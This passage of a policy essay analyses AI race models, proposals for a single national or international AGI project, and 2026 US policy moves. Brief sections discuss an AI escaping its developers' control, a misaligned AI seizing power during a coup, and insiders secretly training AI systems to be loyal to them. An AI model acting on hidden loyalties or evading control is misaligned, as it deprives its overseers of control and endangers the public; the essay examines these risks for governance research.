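| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
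| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/n, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, chooses m/n, where m is the highest possible capability. Only a team with capability m is therefore as careful as a team without this information. Weaker teams are less careful because they expect to lose the race and so give up little by taking risks.

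When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how safe the winner can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by g in capability and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level g lower than the leader's, which would be worth s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up prefers to lose as long as s is no more than g/e, so the leader chooses g/e.

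This resembles the earlier condition that a developer can use only its lead for safety. At full enmity, the leader can use exactly its lead, and at e = 0.5 it can use twice as much, because the runner-up would rather lose than take more risk to win. When m is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Today's leading companies have measured leads of weeks, so they would have very little time for safety.

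More teams can make a race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does. At e = 0.5 and m = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The risk in this example is already small, so this is a weak argument for adding competitors.

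The effect of information is less certain than the table suggests. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024), a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, and one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy can also be harmful. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a slowdown is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

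In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and can't react to each other, so they use information only to decide when to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to restrain each other, because they can respond to a rival's move. Their version is closer to the situation of companies that release models every few weeks and can pause training.

### When safety improvements encourage risk

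Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety trades off against speed at a fixed rate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time how to make a dangerous technology both stronger and safer. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait or deploy any version up to its level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster for both states, while a version one level lower is weaker and safer. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk.

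Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Their behaviour depends on the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20%, both states wait.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have.

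A safety improvement that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would lead both states to stop waiting and deploy, making a disaster more likely. Once the states would deploy anyway, further improvements make a disaster less likely. When enmity is higher, states deploy riskier versions, so safety improvements are less likely to backfire.

Competition could weaken the plan to make alignment cheaper, because developers may use part of the saving to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies carried on as before, but they respond by racing harder, so it falls only to 66%.

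Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a larger gap always makes the race safer when teams know each other's capabilities. A state that is slightly behind may deploy its weaker technology at once, because it sees no other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. The laggard deploys early when enmity is high and the weaker technology works fairly well. Otherwise it waits, and the uneven race is safer.

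The same pattern appears with three states. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weaker technology works well, while one leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the weaker technology works badly. The gap between competitors and their fear of each other can therefore matter as much as their number.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models give more attention to companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (quoted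 in UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can put resources into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when only a few firms are competing.

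Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that outperforms the best scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

| Competitors | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
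|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the value of a head start to make three companies choose 50%, so these figures are not forecasts. In a version where three racing companies have a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still reduces that chance to about 4%.

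The common rule works so much better because it changes what a company gains from delay. Gan measures danger by total hazard, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When three companies race, each accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts total hazard by at least 0.083, because the company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and falls behind its rivals by waiting. With two companies the threshold is 0.05. Under the common rule it is 0.0025, because all the companies slow down together and none falls behind.

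A company that slows to the common rule's pace by itself reduces the risk much less than the rule does. Its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capabilities work only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise to slow down would lead rivals to do the same. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by slowing or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize.

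Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. Gan leaves out that real publication is delayed and also helps foreign rivals.

### What the models leave out

Having many winners weakens the pressure to race but does not reliably end it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, one team wins the whole prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams instead share the market in proportion to their speed, and customers may abandon those caught ignoring safety. If a careless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, it gets 60% of the market instead of all of it, so it has less to gain from ignoring safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms also keep earning until a disaster happens. They hold back without any outside rule if the danger is high enough,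 but always race if it is low.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk of an accident falls on the careless developer itself. Its rivals could then carry on after an accident, and would no longer have to hurry to stop it from ruining them too. But Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when a disaster mainly harmed the state that caused it, because each state still wanted to win.

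Armstrong's model fixes the number of teams, but real mergers leave room for newcomers. If five teams merged into two and three outsiders then caught up, five teams would be racing again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably could not compete at the frontier, but a merger would not remove those that could.

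Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently, whereas real followers copy and steal from the leader. If theft halved every gap in capability, the leader could maintain only half as much safety. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, and m and e both set to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 67% to 83%.

In the model, a lone team chooses total safety and achieves it. A real one could misunderstand its own AI, trust a bad test or hurry for political reasons. When m and e are 1, a lone team would do worse than two racing teams that avoided such mistakes only if its own chance of failing this way were above 50%. The model also counts any safe AI as a success, even if its owner uses it to dominate everyone else.

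### Which conclusions survive

The safest conclusion is that reducing enmity helps. It never increases the risk in Armstrong's model or Stafford's, and it doesn't require anyone to merge or keep newcomers out.

Fewer competitors usually make a race safer if they are about equally strong and there is one big prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves the outcome only in some circumstances, and that adding a cautious public competitor can also help. A merger that leaves one rival behind and desperate could be worse than no merger.

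Information has no consistent effect. Whether it makes a race more dangerous depends on whether competitors can respond to what they learn.

Binding rules on speed seem to reduce risk more than a modest drop in the number of competitors. In Gan's scenario, going from five companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, while a speed rule that binds three companies lowers it by 69. The effect of voluntary measures is less certain, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well the measures adopted by leading developers work in the long term.

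For a careful developer with a costly method, a race between two competitors is better than a race among five but may still leave too little room for safety. In Armstrong's basic model, going from five teams to two raises the safety level by 0.3, and going from two to one raises it by 0.5. In Gan's formula, a single company would behave as companies do under the common rule, so going from two to one would lower the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points. Both models leave out a lone developer's mistakes, so they probably overstate the gain from removing the last rival.

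## Would a single national or international AGI project remove the pressure?

A single national or international project that did all frontier AGI development in its jurisdiction would remove a careful developer's rivals there without anyone having to attack them. A developer planning a pivotal act has to finish both its safety work and the act before its rivals catch up. A project with no rivals would need no pivotal act and face no such deadline, so it could take twice as long as a reckless developer would. It could also keep running a slow, expensive AI afterwards, because no competitor would take its customers.

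The time a project gains depends on how much of the world it covers. If the American companies merged, their nearest rivals would be Chinese developers, so their lead would grow from about seven weeks to about seven months. The hypothetical developer with 12 months of work left could then accept a safety tax of 58% instead of 13%. A worldwide project would have no fixed time limit, as long as the ban on outside work held.

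An allied project would face the same Chinese rivals as an American one. Its lead might be longer, because the members could pool money and chips and refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to anyone else.

Only a worldwide project would remove the pressure altogether. If a national project uses its whole lead for safety work, it finishes at the same time as its rival's unsafe AGI. It then has to compete with that AGI, stop it or negotiate, as a careful company does today with its domestic rivals.

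### Four models

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. A year earlier, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI.

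William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that an AGI project could be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) developed the idea into a detailed plan. Others would copy CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together.

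| Proposal | Members | Who controls it | What stops outsiders | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project-style programme | The United States | The US government, with private companies | Nothing, since the aim is to win a race | None specified |
| MAGIC | Countries that sign the agreement | The member states | A global moratorium and a cap on computing power | Closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances |
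| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding democracies, with others free to buy in | The US has 52% of the votes, but major decisions need wider support | Members ban outside frontier training, and countries that continue it lose AI-related trade | Kill switches, an encrypted model, tests for loss of control |
| CERN for AI | Usually a group of European or allied states | The member states | Nothing | Differ between versions |

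The commission wanted the United States to win a race against other countries, so its programme would have removed competition only at home. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reports that it stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. The federal government has not taken over AGI development, and competing companies still carry it out. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

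MAGIC comes closest to removing the pressure, because its members would ban all other advanced AI development while letting narrow AI flourish. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a global limit on computing power would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race. The ban would therefore take the pressure off, while the shared laboratory would mainly give countries a reason to accept the ban, since they would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether such a moratorium is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. No government has set up the consortium.

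"CERN for AI" can mean anything from a safety laboratory to a pool of computers. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a plan to build very large computing centres, shared by European scientists and companies, to CERN. Such centres help Europeans compete, but they don't stop anyone else from building AGI. CERN's founding treaty also requires it to publish its results, which would not suit a project trying to keep dangerous methods secret. MacAskill and Hadshar think AGI's uses will be mainly commercial, so neither a weapons programme nor a physics laboratory is a close match for an AGI project.

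### What Intelsat shows

Intelsat is the only one of these models that began as a commercial monopoly shared between governments. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled that. In August 1962 Congress created a company to run the American side. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the globe by 1969.

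The voting rules gave the United States control, but it couldn't make every decision alone. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Most decisions were unanimous.

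The quick deal required a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management away from the American company. By the 1990s Intelsat was losing business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control, but much weaker evidence that a shared project can keep others out. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, and Intelsat could ignore it because it stayed small and a second satellite network harmed nobody. A second AGI project might kill people who had nothing to do with it. MacAskill and Hadshar leave enforcement to future work, including how to hold a member to its promises if it gains a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that Intelsat is a promising model if there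 is to be an international AGI project, but they don't claim that such a project is desirable.

The 2026 plan fills in many of the missing details. Its founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. So is Taiwan, but the plan leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. The United States holds 52% of the equity, the other founders share 15%, countries that stop training frontier models share 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Only countries get votes.

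A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment or the release of the model need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. Training speed is not on the plan's list of major decisions, however, so the United States could probably set it alone, and that speed determines how large a safety tax the project can bear.

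The other founders' main protection is physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project once it had AGI. But a kill switch protects people only if its holder dares to use it and the host country hasn't found a way to disable it.

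The plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, but the plan's author would gladly accept this in exchange for being able to stop and start development, and thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether members use the lead to slow down.

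A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* also thought that preventing leaks would be hard, if not impossible, when several countries share the technology. Restricting full technical access to a few founding members would help, but it would leave most of the world dependent on them. The 2026 plan is a work in progress, and its author doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

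### Would one country's project calm the race?

A government that merges its AI companies to beat a foreign rival may frighten that rival into doing the same. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. But a rival that believes this too can't safely let the United States win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy.

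They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A small game with invented numbers shows the difference. Two countries each choose whether to race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this game, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, because winning a race alone is dangerous even for the winner. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however likely the other country was to hold back.

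A country that thinks its rival is 75% likely to show restraint holds back. If the rival then announces a national programme to win the race and the country's estimate falls to 50%, it races too. Inspections and credible promises could raise the estimate, which is why Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable. Their argument won't persuade someone who believes that the winner could control its AI and suffer no retaliation, because that person will put the value of racing alone higher, closer to 5.

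Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the same problem in terms of the length of the lead. Pooling every Western chip might speed up an American project, and a country that is further ahead can go more slowly later without being overtaken. Suppose the United States needs 12 months to reach AGI and China needs 19. If pooling makes American work 25% faster, the United States needs 9.6 months and its lead grows from 7 months to 9.4. But if China responds by working 20% faster, it needs only 15.8 months, and the lead shrinks to 6.2. A Chinese speed-up of about 14% would cancel the gain.

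Forethought's researchers give other reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Hendrycks and his colleagues also expect any bid for superintelligence to attract sabotage.

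Even a longer lead might go unused, because a government that justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause when a pause mattered most. The researchers admit that they could be wrong about China's response. China might lack the chips to keep up, which would give a single American project more time and less reason to hurry.

### One target and one point of failure

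A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into, and it could get the government's best protection. But it would be the most valuable target in the world, so spies would start earlier and try harder. It could even have more weak points than several companies if it had more staff and buildings than all of them combined. Forethought's researchers think merging the companies would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal the model. They also think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them, but they note that they are not security experts.

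People who object to having a single point of failure sometimes overlook how many points of failure there are already. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes control, independently of the others. The effect of having four projects instead of one depends on what happens after an escape:

- If any escaped AI ruins everyone, four projects carry a 34% risk and one carries 10%.
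- If the other projects' safe AIs can always contain an escaped one, disaster requires all four to fail, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. One project still carries a 10% risk.

Someone who thinks a single unsafe deployment would kill everyone should therefore prefer one project, unless merging made it so careless that its risk rose above 34%, while someone who trusts defensive AI should prefer several. Real projects use similar methods and hire from one another, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, which would move both figures for four projects towards 10%.

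### Who would control it?

Forethought's researchers think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would combine the resources of every company, leave no experts at rival companies to expose its misconduct, and work more closely with the government than several projects could. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, because no competitors would push it to offer better products to more people at lower prices. It could keep its strongest systems for itself and leave everyone else much weaker.

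Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how this could end in a small group, or even one person, seizing power in an established democracy. In their summary of *AI-enabled coups*, they point out that even dictators today depend on others, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI that surpasses the best experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could change this in three ways:

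- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone inside an AI project could secretly train its systems to serve them, and later copies might carry the same loyalty into the army.
- A few people could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves while the rest of society used weaker AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With a single project, there would be no independent suppliers to choose from, and secret loyalties would be harder to catch because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them.

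A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to check it. If so, the people in charge of a single project could undo its safety benefits by using its AI to attempt a coup.

One reply is that having several companies could also lead to concentrated power, because one might improve its AI so quickly that it left the others behind. Forethought's researchers take this risk seriously but think rules could prevent it. For example, a rule could require the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit how far ahead it could get.

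The other reply is that a single project could have strong checks. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, while the law barred the project from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. The researchers doubt these checks would last, because a project with overwhelming power could ignore them, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. An international project might have better protection, since each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards.

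The researchers stress that their conclusion is very uncertain and depends on how dangerous they think misaligned AI is. They put the chance that it causes catastrophe below 10%, and they don't expect a single project to reduce that chance much. Suppose instead that a merger cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but added five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. The merger would remove two points of takeover risk if that risk started at 10%, and ten points if it started at 50%. The benefit would equal the added dictatorship risk at 25%, so people who agree about everything else can disagree about a merger because they disagree about alignment.

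### Hurrying without a rival

A single project may still rush. Teams inside it could compete for computing power, promotion or credit for solving a problem first, and the officials who funded it would want results. The 2026 plan for an international project estimates that the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a government that had spent that much might be reluctant to leave the system unused while researchers checked it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project kept working after Germany's defeat, even though no remaining rival was close to a bomb.

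A monopoly would also lose the benefits of competition. Companies sometimes publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, look for faults in each other's systems, or build safer products because customers want them. But rivalry between teams in one organisation is easier to control than a race between companies, because the same managers can change everyone's deadlines. Some critics of Forethought's 2024 note expect centralisation to greatly slow AI progress. This would help a careful developer if foreign rivals slowed down as well.

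Governments could get some of the same benefits without a full merger. Forethought's researchers suggest that one project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second arrangement resembles the common speed rule in Gan's model, which did better than merging five companies into two.

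Another alternative, *open global investment*, would leave AGI development to one or more companies but encourage investors from many countries to buy shares. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* presents it as more practical than a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat if AGI arrives soon. Wide ownership would spread the profits and might make foreign governments feel less need to build rivals, but it would not stop the companies from racing each other.

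### The autumn of 2026

President Trump has moved towards closer contact with AI companies, but not towards merging them. On September 29, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for slower progress, the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI…* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to self-police that Trump called "morally binding". Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, says each developer also agreed to place independent evaluators inside its laboratories.

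Evaluators who can see inside every company could check whether all of them were obeying a shared speed limit, but the accord doesn't appear to set one. The same article suggests a second accord, under which each developer would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve users instead of improving its own AI. By one estimate, they now use less than 40% for this. The article also mentions that the companies asked for an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate on safety, a request the writer hopes the accord will end. Without some exemption, competition law could stop companies from slowing down together or merging.

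In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The task force will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend the federal government's role. Counting from the announcement, its report is due around February 1, 2027. The report could recommend a national project, but the force's reported instructions concern risks, incident reporting and the government's response under existing powers.

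The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the task force coordinates prosecutions and tries to protect American AI from misuse. It doesn't develop AI or take control of companies.

The nearest thing to a joint national effort is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research. Townhall's writer reports that several leading developers have promised it $2.4 billion of computing power, but they remain separate companies and continue to train their own models. Some people on the American left want to go much further, and Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the government to seize the AI companies. Nationalising them would end the race between American companies, but putting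 them all under one president would create the concentration of power that worries Forethought's researchers.

The United States and China have agreed to talk, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they would hold their first session by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and opening a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

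Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and he had said in September that he didn't want to govern AI together with Xi. A worldwide project like MAGIC would need the two countries to govern AI together.

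None of these steps moves towards a single project. The dialogue might make one slightly easier to imagine later, because a channel for reporting accidents gives each government some experience of the other's honesty. But in the trust dilemma, a country has to believe that its rival is holding back, and it would learn little from an accident warning about how fast the rival is training its next model.
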